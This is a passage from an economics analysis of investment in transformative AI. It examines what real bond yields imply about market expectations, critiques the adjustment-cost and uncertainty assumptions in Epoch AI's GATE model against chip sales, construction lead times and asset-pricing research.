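It follows that investors don't expect transformative AI within the next few decades. The forum post also allows that the fourth premise may be false and that markets may badly underestimate how soon the technology will arrive.

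Bonds suit this test better than stocks, because beliefs about AI could push stock prices up or down. Faster growth could raise future profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what those profits are worth today, and human extinction would make the shares worthless. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) also predicts that beliefs about AI will affect assets with no direct connection to it, such as US government bonds.

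Chow and colleagues illustrate the expected size of the effect with a 1% discount rate and an η of 1. Growth of 1% a year then implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. The yield on a 30-year bond with a single payment at the end is roughly the average of the rates over those 30 years, so it should be about 11.7% if everyone were certain that 30% growth would begin in 20 years.

Certainty matters a great deal here. A payment would be worth almost nothing to someone who had become enormously rich, so nearly all of the bond's value comes from the possible futures in which AI disappoints. With the same numbers, the 30-year real yield depends on the probability of explosive growth like this:

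| Chance that 30% growth begins in 20 years | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

If the explosion would begin in ten years instead of 20, a 50% chance of it would imply an only slightly higher yield, 4.3% instead of 4.1%. A 50% chance of extinction within the 30 years would also imply 4.3%. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but weak evidence that they consider it very unlikely. A one-in-four chance would add less than a percentage point to the yield, and many other things could raise it by as much.

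### The evidence from 89 countries

Chow and colleagues tested whether expected growth raises real rates in practice, using professional forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years in 89 countries. They measured real rates from inflation-linked bonds where these existed. Elsewhere, they subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. In both cases they also subtracted an estimate of default risk.

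When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average, with estimates ranging from about 0.2 to 1. The relationship was positive in every version of the test, but changes in expected growth never explained more than 10% of the variation in rates. The paper also mentions causal evidence from patents, but the 2023 draft marks that part as in progress.

Under the Ramsey rule, 0.53 is an estimate of η, much lower than GATE's 1.45. Errors in measuring expected growth may have pushed it down. Even if the estimate is right, raising growth from 3% to 30% would add about 14 percentage points to real rates, which would be easy to notice. But this is a huge extrapolation, because Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. Their data therefore provide little evidence about a growth increase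 more than 50 times as large.

The evidence on extinction is less direct. One study found that people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but it doesn't show the effect on interest rates.

### Objections to the test

One objection is that too few investors have considered these possibilities to affect prices. A commenter on *AGI and the EMH*, the LessWrong copy of the forum post, warned against trusting markets on a question that traders may never have thought about. Chow and colleagues reply that ordinary savers don't need to foresee anything as long as investors in financial markets do. But those investors need enough money or credit to move a very large market.

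The objection is weaker now than it was in 2023, because AI news regularly moves stock and bond prices. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin points out that people in San Francisco are committing tens of billions of dollars because they believe a transformation is close. Bond investors have evidently heard the case and are not convinced, although an investor can follow AI closely without having seriously considered 30% growth.

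A more damaging objection is that the gains may be uneven. Suppose each person has an even chance of seeing their consumption quadruple or halve, and can't insure against the outcome. Average consumption more than doubles. But with an η of 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to the losers as it is today and a quarter as much to the winners, so its expected value rises by 12.5%. People would then want to save more, and the safe interest rate would fall.

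Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which people differ in what they gain or lose. Growth in that model rises from 2% to 11%, while the safe rate falls to nearly zero. Wachter and Wachter treat everyone alike but make growth uncertain. They expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, but the safe rate in their model rises by only half a percentage point because people save as a precaution. Chow and colleagues accept that rates could fall if AI left some people worse off. This considerably weakens their first premise, because people who expect AI to take their jobs may expect to become poorer and so have more reason to save.

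The effect on interest rates also depends on what the growth consists of. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede that new products could keep extra money valuable no matter how rich people became. For example, if people expected AI to produce a treatment for aging, they might save to buy it. Rates might also stay low if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's. Neither exception would apply if people expected extinction.

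Capital also crosses borders, so a country's interest rate doesn't depend only on its own growth. Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that AI-driven growth elsewhere could raise rates in Europe even if Europe adopted little AI. This is not a serious problem for the test itself, because transformative AI would raise growth worldwide. But if lenders move money to wherever it earns most, national rates will stay close together even when growth forecasts differ, so the cross-country figure of 0.53 may understate the effect of a worldwide boom.

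### Real yields in late 2026

Real yields have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote their paper, though not to levels that would suggest confidence in explosive growth:

| Date | US government bond | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 10-year | 1.6% |
| March 31, 2026 | 30-year | 2.75% |
| November 6, 2026 | 10-year | 2.63% |
| November 16, 2026 | 10-year | 2.92% |

The November figures come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Halperin gave the March figure in the Mercatus Center interview and called it the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He calls the test a "simple gut check" that can rule out confidence in a very rapid takeoff. He also says even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

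The ten-year real yield rose by 1.3 percentage points between the end of 2022 and mid-November 2026. If that increase came entirely from higher expected growth, the cross-country estimate would imply that investors had raised their forecasts of annual growth by about 2.5 points. If it came entirely from the possibility of transformative AI within ten years, investors would have to put the chance of that at 12% or more. Both are upper limits on what AI has probably contributed, because much else has changed.

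Monetary policy also affects yields. According to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026), yields climbed in November because investors feared that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates to slow inflation. In October, yields had dropped when AI stocks fell and investors rushed into government bonds. Chow and colleagues would predict a fall in yields after bad news about AI, but a flight to safety would also lower yields.

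Nominal yields also moved a lot within the year. The 30-year yield rose from 4.632% in February to 5.664% on October 5, then fell to 5.295% on November 23, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Days later, the 10-year yield was 4.85%, down from 5.12% in mid-November. 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026) attributes this decline to demand for long-term bonds, even though inflation was still high.

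Over longer periods, real rates depend on the supply of assets, including government debt, and on how much people want to save, which has changed as populations age and retirements lengthen. Halperin thinks AI companies' borrowing is probably raising rates too, so a higher yield could reflect data center construction as well as beliefs about what the data centers will achieve.

Faster growth could also hold down yields on government bonds by making public debt easier to repay. Wachter and Wachter estimate that two extra percentage points of annual growth would leave American debt about 45% lower relative to the economy after 30 years. Investors would then demand less compensation for the risk of default, so yields could rise by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points less than the safe rate.

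The rise in real yields has mattered little so far to someone deciding whether to buy chips. Adding 1.3 percentage points to the required return raises the user cost of GATE's chips from 54 cents to about 55, an increase of 2%.

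## Adjustment costs and construction times

Higher interest rates barely change the cost of using a chip, but trying to buy a very large number of chips at once could multiply their price. Chipmakers would have to pay for overtime, bid for scarce equipment and hire engineers away from other industries. Economists call the extra cost of expanding quickly an adjustment cost. It is convex if each additional unit bought in the same year costs more than the one before, which gives investors a reason to spread their purchases over time.

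### Ordinary capital and Tobin's q

For factories, roads and other ordinary capital, *GATE* uses a standard quadratic formula:

spending = I + a × I² / (2K)

In Epoch AI's model, the last unit of capital bought in a year costs 1 + a × I/K times the normal price, where I is the value of the new capital at normal prices, K is the existing stock, and a determines how much faster investment raises costs. Epoch AI sets a at one year, loosely based on British estimates of one to three. The last unit therefore costs 1.065 times the normal price if investors only replace the 6.5% of the stock that wears out, and twice the normal price if they double the stock in a single year.

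The paper's explanation of this setting seems to swap the share of spending that is lost with the share that becomes capital. It says that investors who spend an amount equal to the whole stock in one year lose about 70% of the money to adjustment costs, but the formula gives a loss of 27%, with the other 73% becoming capital.

How much investors buy depends on what the new capital will be worth to them. The economist James Tobin summarized this in 1969 with a ratio now called Tobin's q, the value of an additional unit of installed capital divided by its normal purchase price. Investors keep buying until the last unit costs exactly what it is worth. With a at one year, this means

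I/K = q − 1

If an installed machine is worth 10% more than its normal price, q is 1.1 and investors add 10% of the existing stock that year. All their beliefs about the future affect this decision through q. An investor who is certain of full automation assigns chips a high q, but how many they buy this year also depends on how steeply adjustment costs rise with investment.

### GATE's steeper formula for chips

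Epoch AI gives compute a much steeper cost, reasoning that producing many chips in a short time greatly raises the cost of the last ones. If x is the year's additions as a share of the existing stock, GATE's default formula is

spending = value of the existing stock × ((2x + 1)⁴ − 1) / 8

The value of the stock is at normal prices, meaning prices without any surcharge. The exponent is 4, the 2 is a timescale in years, and the 8 is their product. The last chip bought costs (2x + 1)³ times the normal price:

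| Yearly additions as a share of the stock | Price of the last chip | Average price of chips | Price of the last unit of ordinary capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 times normal | 1.3 times normal | 1.1 times normal |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 27 | 10 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 74 | 24 | 2.6 |
| 2.3 | 176 | 53 | 3.3 |

Epoch AI based the two-year timescale on a study of 635 chip plants built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. It had no comparable source for the exponent, and chose 4 because ordinary capital has an exponent of 2 and the chip supply chain is harder to expand. It acknowledges that the adjustment costs for compute are highly uncertain.

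The formula wrongly treats a high level of production as an expansion, as the row for 0.3 shows. GATE's chips wear out at 30% a year, so buyers must replace 30% of the stock each year to keep it constant, and the last of these replacements costs four times the normal price. But an industry that already makes that many chips every year doesn't need overtime or new plants to do it again.

### What $25 trillion would buy

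The surcharge also affects how to interpret the $25 trillion that GATE's planner invests in AI in 2025. By default, the model starts with 10²⁸ FLOP per year of compute, and one dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP per year, so the whole stock is worth only $10 billion without the surcharge.

If all $25 trillion went to hardware at that opening rate, the formula would add about 5.4 times the existing stock. Those chips would be worth $54 billion at normal prices, and the other 99.8% of the money would be adjustment cost. The planner would get the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, the chip on which Epoch AI bases its price, for more than $14 million each.

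This calculation uses GATE's published formula and default values, but Epoch AI doesn't report the result. Potlogea and Ho don't say how much of the $25 trillion goes to hardware. The 10²⁸ figure is only part of the estimated world total, and the program may handle the rest differently. With a starting stock of 3 × 10²⁹, the higher estimate that *GATE* cites, the same money would add about twice the stock. Adjustment costs would still take 98% of the money.

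The $25 trillion is therefore a poor measure of how many chips the planner wants. A planner who values early automation enough will pay almost any surcharge, and a steep surcharge formula makes even a moderate number of chips extremely expensive.

### Checking the formula against actual sales

Epoch AI has since collected data that allow a direct test. Its *AI Chip Sales* database estimates how many AI chips the largest designers have sold and converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. GATE's default stock corresponds to about 320,000 H100-equivalents. The database's quarterly estimates add up to 5.3 million sold in 2024 alone, for about $108 billion.

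GATE starts with $200 billion of annual spending on AI hardware. Under the default formula, that would buy only about 400,000 H100s, at nearly $500,000 each. The database leaves out servers, networks and buildings, but these could explain only a small part of the difference.

Some of the error comes from the low starting stock. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A larger starting stock would reduce the surcharge because any given purchase would be a smaller share of the stock.

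But even with the right stock, the formula gives implausibly high chip prices at actual growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 4.1. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the latest year's growth at 2.6-fold. Ignoring replacements, these rates mean yearly additions of 2.3 and 1.6 times the stock, which in the formula raise the price of the last chip to 176 and 74 times the normal price. Treating growth as continuous rather than as one yearly purchase lowers the 74 to about 25, which is still far too high.

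In terms of Tobin's q, a price of 74 times normal would make sense only if an installed H100 were worth $2.3 million. Renting one out nonstop for a year at $3 an hour would bring in $26,000 before electricity costs.

Chip prices show no sign of such a surcharge. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia, the average price of an H100-equivalent fell 38%, from about $26,800 in the third quarter of 2023 to $16,600 two years later, while the computing power Nvidia sold per quarter rose almost sevenfold. Hardware progress at GATE's starting rate of 27.5% a year would lower the price by the same 38% over two years.

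The steady price trend is informative because growth in computing power slowed. If growth had also been steady, the surcharge would have been constant and would not have affected the trend. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions of computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Under GATE's formula, that slowdown should have made chips much cheaper, beyond the effect of better technology. Epoch AI assumes a single average price for each chip model, so it could miss a temporary shortage premium, although one that multiplied prices by 25 would be hard to miss.

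Supplier margins give a rough upper limit on the premium. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 57% in fiscal 2023, a weak year, and 75% in fiscal 2025. The price therefore rose from about 2.3 times the direct cost to four times. If scarcity caused the whole increase, it made chips about 70% more expensive. Companies that supply Nvidia may also have charged more, but reaching GATE's multiples would take much larger increases.

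A high margin also differs from GATE's adjustment cost. When Nvidia charges more because chips are scarce, its shareholders receive the money and can spend it, whereas the adjustment cost uses up output that nobody gets to consume. Epoch AI also based its normal price on what H100s sold for during the boom, so that price already included any shortage premium before the formula added another.

Users can reduce the price of the last chip at 2.6-fold growth from 74 times normal to 6.8 times by choosing the lowest permitted exponent, 3, and the shortest timescale, one year. That is closer to the evidence but still too high.

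The formula probably fails because it compares new AI chips only with existing AI chips. Chip plants also serve makers of phones and computers, so AI companies could expand quickly by taking over some of that capacity. This becomes harder as AI's share of the industry grows. Epoch AI notes that annual capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion and that faster growth in compute production would require "dramatic economic changes". It also expects that a compute crunch, if one occurs, would raise the price of access to the best AI models. A steep surcharge may therefore be more realistic for a future surge than for the past few years.

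### Projects that money cannot speed up

In GATE, the planner can always get more chips this year by paying more. In Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982), by contrast, a project takes four quarters to finish, and the investor pays an equal share of the cost in each. The project produces nothing until it is complete, and the investor cannot finish it sooner by paying more.

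Under this rule, if chip plants take two years to build and the planner starts a thousand of them in January 2025, they add nothing to the supply of chips until 2027. Epoch AI used the same two-year construction time to calibrate GATE, but represented it as an extra cost that the planner could pay to avoid waiting.

Construction time alone doesn't prevent a surge in spending. In the small economy where spending 40 doubles output, the planner would pay everything in year one even if output took 45 years to respond. Spreading payments over a two-year project would roughly halve first-year spending, but the planner could still start as many projects as it could afford. A realistic model must also limit how many plants the industry can start at once, because the plants all need the same specialized machines and workers.

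Construction times can change too. Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE, concludes that the model in effect leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could greatly speed up the construction of chip plants. This is a fair criticism of GATE's fixed surcharge and of any fixed construction time. But even if robots built plants faster, the wait for permits might not get shorter.

### Lead times in 2025 and 2026

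An AI data center needs chips, a building and electricity. Extra spending on one of these achieves little while another is missing, and the wait for each can be very different.

Chip plants are among the slowest facilities to build. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. That took considerably longer than the 1.6 to 2.2 years given in Epoch AI's historical source.

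A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Manufacturers can expand packaging capacity faster than they can open a new chip plant, and TSMC aimed to roughly double its packaging capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Memory was harder to get. The Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already reserved its entire output for 2026.

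Production can rise suddenly when expansions planned much earlier are ready. Broadcom helps Google make its own AI chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and that their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful. Broadcom must have arranged the manufacturing well in advance, so the increase was not an instant response to demand.

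Developers can build data centers quickly if they find a suitable building and power. xAI says it built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, using an empty factory and portable gas turbines. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since then. But Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, expected no site to be much larger than the record holder, Colossus 2, until the second half of 2027. Researchers can make such a forecast more than a year ahead only because sites of that size take so long to build that Colossus 2's competitors are already visibly under construction.

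Construction in established markets has not kept up with demand. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) cites CBRE, a property firm, as finding that capacity under construction in North America's main data center markets fell from 6.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 6 gigawatts a year later. New US project announcements fell from 49 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025 to 25 gigawatts in the fourth. Developers may have moved outside the main markets, and many announced projects never get built. A shortage of buyers is unlikely to explain the declines, since Amazon's cloud business said in October 2026 that its capacity was sold out into 2028, according to *Hyperscalers Stack* in the newsletter Second Order by TKN.

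Electricity can take the longest to obtain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips it tracked would draw more than 10 gigawatts, and data centers typically need about twice as much power as their chips. Many developers want gas turbines, but GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations stretching into 2029. Connecting to the grid can also take years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 began operating nearly five years after its connection request. In northern Virginia, the largest data center market, the utility Dominion warned in 2024 that the largest new sites might wait up to seven years.

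Developers can pay to avoid some of these waits by installing their own generators, buying sites with existing connections or moving abroad. Assuming a construction delay that no amount of spending can shorten is therefore too rigid for a single data center. The assumption is more realistic for the whole world, because buying a turbine reservation doesn't increase the number of turbines produced.

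### Local opposition

Some construction limits are political. Some American communities voted on data centers in November 2026, and opponents often complain of higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

If a local vote blocks a project, developers can look elsewhere, but they may have chosen the site for its land, water and power, and moving means applying for permits and waiting for a grid connection again. None of GATE's adjustment costs represents this well, because spending more on chips doesn't change a vote. Developers might win over some residents by paying for new power plants or local tax cuts, which would turn part of the political limit back into a cost.

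### Charging for changes in spending

Another approach, common in models of the business cycle, is to charge investors for changing how much they spend. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans used a version of this in *Nominal Rigidities and the Dynamic Effects of a Shock to Monetary Policy* (2005). A simple form of it is

new capital = spending × (1 − κ/2 × (g − 1)²)

Here g is this quarter's spending divided by last quarter's, and κ determines the size of the penalty for changing spending. Christiano and colleagues estimated κ at about 2.5. If spending stays constant, there is no penalty, so investors don't pay a surcharge to replace worn-out chips, whereas in GATE they do.

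This fits chip sales after the first rush much better. In Epoch AI's figures, spending on Nvidia's AI chips rose from $9.2 billion in the third quarter of 2023 to $39.5 billion two years later, an average of 20% a quarter. At that rate, the formula implies an adjustment cost of about 5% of spending, which is compatible with the prices and margins described above.

It also rules out GATE's first-year jump. With κ at 2.5, raising spending by more than about 28% in a quarter would leave investors with less new capital than a smaller increase would. At that maximum rate, spending would grow 2.7-fold a year, so the planner would need almost five years to get from an annual rate of $200 billion to $25 trillion, however much it valued early automation.

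The estimate of κ comes from how the whole American economy responds to interest rates, which usually involves much smaller changes. The estimate also fails for the start of the AI boom. Epoch AI's figures imply that spending on Nvidia's AI chips more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2023, and under the formula that spending would have been completely wasted. AI was then a small customer of a large industry and could grow by displacing other customers. A modeler could allow for this by using a low penalty while AI takes a small share of chip production and a higher one as that share grows.

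This formula is the best of the three for a simulation that starts in 2025 or later, if the modeler adds a delay of at least two years between paying for a new plant and receiving its first chips. The penalty limits how quickly investors can increase spending, and the delay prevents them from buying chips that no existing plant could make.

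## Uncertainty and risk aversion

An investor who isn't sure that AI will pay off has a reason to spend less on it, no matter how quickly chipmakers could supply chips. Uncertainty can lower the investor's average expected return. It can also widen the range of possible returns without changing the average, but the wider range matters only to investors who dislike risk.

The small economy shows the difference. Spending 40 in the first year costs 0.51 units of utility, and the gain depends on what the compute does for output:

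| Output from year two on | Average output | Utility gained |
|---|---|---|
| 200 for certain | 200 | 13.9 |
| 100 or 300, with even odds | 200 | 11.0 |
| 150 for certain | 150 | 8.1 |
| 100 or 200, with even odds | 150 | 6.9 |

The planner has logarithmic utility and so prefers the certain outcome in both the pair of cases that average 200 and the pair that average 150. Someone who cared only about averages would be indifferent within each pair. An even chance of failure lowers the planner's utility mainly because it lowers the average. Moving from a certain 200 to an even gamble between 100 and 200 reduces utility by 6.9 units, of which 5.8 come from the lower average and the rest from the planner's dislike of the spread.

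### GATE's uncertainty option

When the uncertainty option in *GATE* is switched on, the planner no longer has perfect foresight about automation and considers several possible automation curves. Each curve gives the share of tasks that AI can do after a given amount of training. The curves are identical at first, but one continues to full automation while the others level off at limits the user chooses. Epoch AI suggests five curves but gives no default limits or probabilities.

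The planner can't tell the curves apart until training passes the point where one of them levels off. If AI keeps automating tasks beyond that point, the planner discards that curve and scales up the probabilities of the others. Suppose the planner starts with a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks, a 25% chance that it stops at 60%, and a 25% chance that it never stops. Once AI can do more than 30% of tasks, the planner assigns a 50% chance to each of the two remaining possibilities.

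The planner chooses spending to maximize

expected welfare = p₁ × W₁ + p₂ × W₂ + …

Each p is the probability of a curve, and each W is the welfare that the plan would produce if that curve were correct. The program keeps a separate plan for every set of curves that is still possible, so the planner accounts for what it will learn later and may delay some spending until then.

However, only the planner's beliefs are uncertain. The simulation always follows the curve that reaches full automation, so the planner's doubts always turn out to be wrong. A user can therefore study a delayed boom but not a bust.

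Potlogea and Ho gave the planner even odds that automation would stop at 30% of tasks or continue to 100%. They also set the research wedge to 10, to represent research benefits that investors don't collect. With both changes, AI investment in the first year fell from 24% of GWP to about 15%. That is still about $16 trillion, or roughly 40 times what the five largest American AI investors spent in 2025. Changing the wedge alone had little effect on investment, so uncertainty about automation probably caused most of the fall, although Potlogea and Ho don't report a test of that uncertainty alone.

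### Why the fall is modest

The pessimistic curve in this test isn't very pessimistic. GATE counts 10% of tasks as automated at the start, so even if progress stops at 30%, the automated share triples. If digital workers are plentiful on those tasks and people move to the rest, output under GATE's production formula would rise by about half, or roughly $55 trillion a year, with no additional factories. That is more than the $50 trillion a year that Potlogea and Ho assign to full automation in their argument for a surge.

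Both curves also require the same early investment. Under GATE's default settings, even with as much help from inference as the model allows, the largest training run must grow about 5,000-fold before AI can do 30% of tasks. Until then, the planner learns nothing about which curve is correct.

Even a project that might achieve nothing at all can be worth a large investment. In the small economy, suppose that the compute either doubles output or has no effect. Spending 40 in the first year is worthwhile if

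p × 13.86 > 0.51

where p is the probability of success. The planner should therefore invest if success is likelier than about 3.7%. An investor who cared only about the average payoff would need a probability of 2%, so risk aversion makes little difference in absolute terms.

The earlier calculation in dollars leads to a similar conclusion. In that calculation, it was worth spending up to $18 trillion a year to bring full automation forward by a decade. That limit falls to about $10 trillion if the chance of success is 50%, and to $2 trillion if it is 10%. It would fall to $381 billion, the amount the five companies actually spent in 2025, only if the planner put the chance of success below 2%. Doubt about success is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could explain much of it in combination with smaller or later benefits.

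### What would reduce investment more

Changing the consequences of success or failure can raise the break-even probability a lot:

| Change to the small economy | Success must be likelier than |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.7% |
| Higher output arrives 20 years later | 10% |
| Failure permanently lowers output to 90 | 16% |
| Success raises output only to 110 | 27% |
| Failure permanently lowers output to 50 | 52% |

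A failed investment might do permanent damage, for example by causing a financial crisis from which the economy never fully recovers. GATE's planner doesn't face this risk, because it loses only the money it spent if a technology disappoints.

The planner also spreads any loss over the whole world, while a real investor may have most of their wealth in one company. Suppose a founder's consumption will double permanently if the company succeeds and halve permanently if it fails. The gamble raises the founder's average consumption if the probability of success is above one in three. With logarithmic utility, the founder would take the gamble only if that probability were above 50%, and with an η of 3, only if it were above 80%. A company that borrows heavily to build data centers takes a similar gamble, since failure could bankrupt it.

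Investors can reduce this kind of risk by owning small shares of many companies, but only if the companies fail for unrelated reasons. If AI stops improving, a hundred AI companies could fail together.

A harsher test of GATE would include a curve on which automation never exceeds 10% of tasks. The published settings allow such a curve, and this test would be more informative than the one with a 30% limit.

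### Separating risk from timing

*GATE* calls η the coefficient of relative risk aversion, but η also determines how much the planner dislikes uneven consumption over time. When the uncertainty option is off, the planner faces no risk, so η affects only how it spreads consumption over time. When the option is on, raising η makes the planner more averse to the risk of failure and also less willing to accept a year of low consumption, even if success were certain.

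Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a way to separate the two in 1989. Their formula first replaces the uncertain future with its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed future that a person would value equally, and then combines that with this year's consumption:

CE = (average of V(next year)^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

V(this year) = ((1 − b) × c^(1−s) + b × CE^(1−s))^(1/(1−s))

V is the value of consumption from a given year onward, c is consumption in that year, CE is the certainty equivalent, and b is the weight on the future, here 1/1.05. γ measures dislike of risk, and s measures dislike of uneven consumption. If either equals 1, the logarithmic version applies. If γ and s are equal, people make the same choices as under the standard formula with η set to that value.

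In the small economy, the break-even probability for spending 40 in the first year becomes:

| | Mild dislike of uneven consumption (s = 1) | Strong dislike of uneven consumption (s = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild dislike of risk (γ = 1) | 3.7% | 26% |
| Strong dislike of risk (γ = 6) | 12% | 61% |

A GATE user who raised η from 1 to 6 to represent cautious investors would move from 3.7% to 61%. Most of that increase would come from giving the planner a stronger preference for steady consumption over time, which the user may not have intended. If only risk aversion rises, the planner still invests when success is fairly unlikely.

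Wachter and Wachter give risk aversion and the dislike of uneven consumption separate values, 3 and 1. In the small economy, the break-even probability is 6.6% with these values and 12% if both are 3.

### AI assets as a risk or as insurance

Investors care about when an asset pays as well as how much its return varies. If AI shares do well only when everyone is getting richer, their payoffs come when extra money matters least, and investors will demand a higher average return to hold them. If AI shares do well when workers lose their jobs, they insure against that loss, and investors will accept a lower return. Economists disagree about which description fits.

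Wachter and Wachter support the first. Everyone in their model shares in an AI boom, and the equity premium, the extra return that investors require on stocks compared with safe assets, rises by about three percentage points. Their estimate that AI has become 2.7 times as productive assumes that companies' required return stays at 15%. If the boom raised that return to 18%, companies would have to believe that AI had become roughly three times as productive to justify the same capital spending.

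*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) argues that households value AI stocks as insurance against a sudden advance in AI. In the main example, such an advance raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' share of dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Households would like to own part of every company that benefits, but founders and early investors hold much of the equity, and some of the companies don't exist yet. Public AI stocks are the best protection available, so households bid up their prices.

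With a 1% chance of such an advance each year, AI stocks cost 26.5 times their annual dividends and other stocks cost 13.3 times theirs. With a 0.1% chance, the multiples are 10.4 and 9.8. The gap is smaller if the advance might kill everyone, because insurance has no value when nobody survives to use it. Chen had AI agents write most of the paper and warns in a preface that one result, about households blocking AI development, is incorrect as written. The stock prices don't depend on that result.

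Chen's parameters imply that with a 1% yearly chance, AI stocks return about 7% a year on average and a safe bond pays about 10%, so the premium on AI stocks is about minus three percentage points. This is only a rough guide, because real bonds pay far less than 10%. Wachter and Wachter's equity premium rises by about three percentage points.

Raising or lowering the required return by three percentage points would not change chip purchases much. In GATE, adding three points to the return that the planner requires at normal growth would raise the yearly cost of using a dollar's worth of chips from 54 to 57 cents, and subtracting three would lower it to 51. In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies would want about 10% less AI capital if the required return rose from 15% to 18%, and about 12% more if it fell to 12%. The effect is larger for training that pays off ten years later. Three extra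 points would cut today's value of a dollar of those benefits from 42 to 32 cents, and three fewer would raise it to 56 cents.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes shares riskier in the sense that matters to Wachter and Wachter. In *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025) studied American companies' hiring of AI-skilled workers from 2010 to 2018. They measured each company's market beta, the percentage by which its shares tend to move when the whole market moves by 1%. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with a 0.05 increase in beta. At an equity premium of five percentage points, that would add only a quarter of a point to the required return. The increase was larger on days when the market did well, and the total volatility of the shares didn't change significantly. In *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating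 Performance Less Volatile* (2025), the same researchers found that sales, earnings and cash flows became steadier at companies that invested more in AI. A company's own results can therefore become more predictable while the risk of its shares becomes harder to diversify away. But these companies were mostly using AI rather than building data centers for it, and this was before the current boom.

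Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, compared stocks by how closely their prices followed growth in AI use. From January 2024 to April 2026, the most exposed fifth earned 0.6 percentage points a week more than the least exposed fifth, or more than 30 points a year. This gap looks more like the result of unexpected good news than a return that investors required in advance for taking risk, and Borri and colleagues accept that changing expectations could explain it.

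The insurance argument only holds if AI hurts workers when it helps shareholders. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, found some support for this in 34.8 million American job postings. They estimated each company's exposure from how closely its shares followed growth in the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with several steps. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months, mainly in junior jobs. But advertised wages didn't fall, and slower growth in postings doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. Workers also need to own AI shares to use them as insurance, and wealthy households own most shares.

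Bond prices fit the insurance argument better. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), an updated version of *Pricing Transformative AI*, examines 30 releases of major AI models. Long-term US government bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that forecasters treated as good news about AI progress. If everyone shared the gains, this would mean that good news about AI lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or made an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, less likely. Either would be an odd response to progress. The falls make more sense if investors expect the gains to go to owners of risky assets while other households save more to protect themselves. The paper also cites a study by Björkegren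 in which yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download. This fits the insurance argument if downloadable models spread the gains more widely. However, good news about AI could also lower yields by making government debt safer.

Both views can be right about different shares. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, argue that innovation harms existing companies and older workers, who can't insure themselves against future innovators. This risk can raise the return investors require from the stock market as a whole, while they accept lower returns from companies likely to displace others. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, argues that the opportunities in AI lower companies' expected returns, while uncertainty about regulation raises them.

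### Unknown odds

GATE's planner has a probability for each automation curve. Real investors may not trust any probability they could assign, and many people dislike that kind of uncertainty more than risk with known probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

Daniel Ellsberg described the classic test of aversion to unknown odds in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever color wins. No single estimate of the mixture can justify this, because the second urn would have to hold fewer than 50 balls of each color, which is impossible with 100 balls in total.

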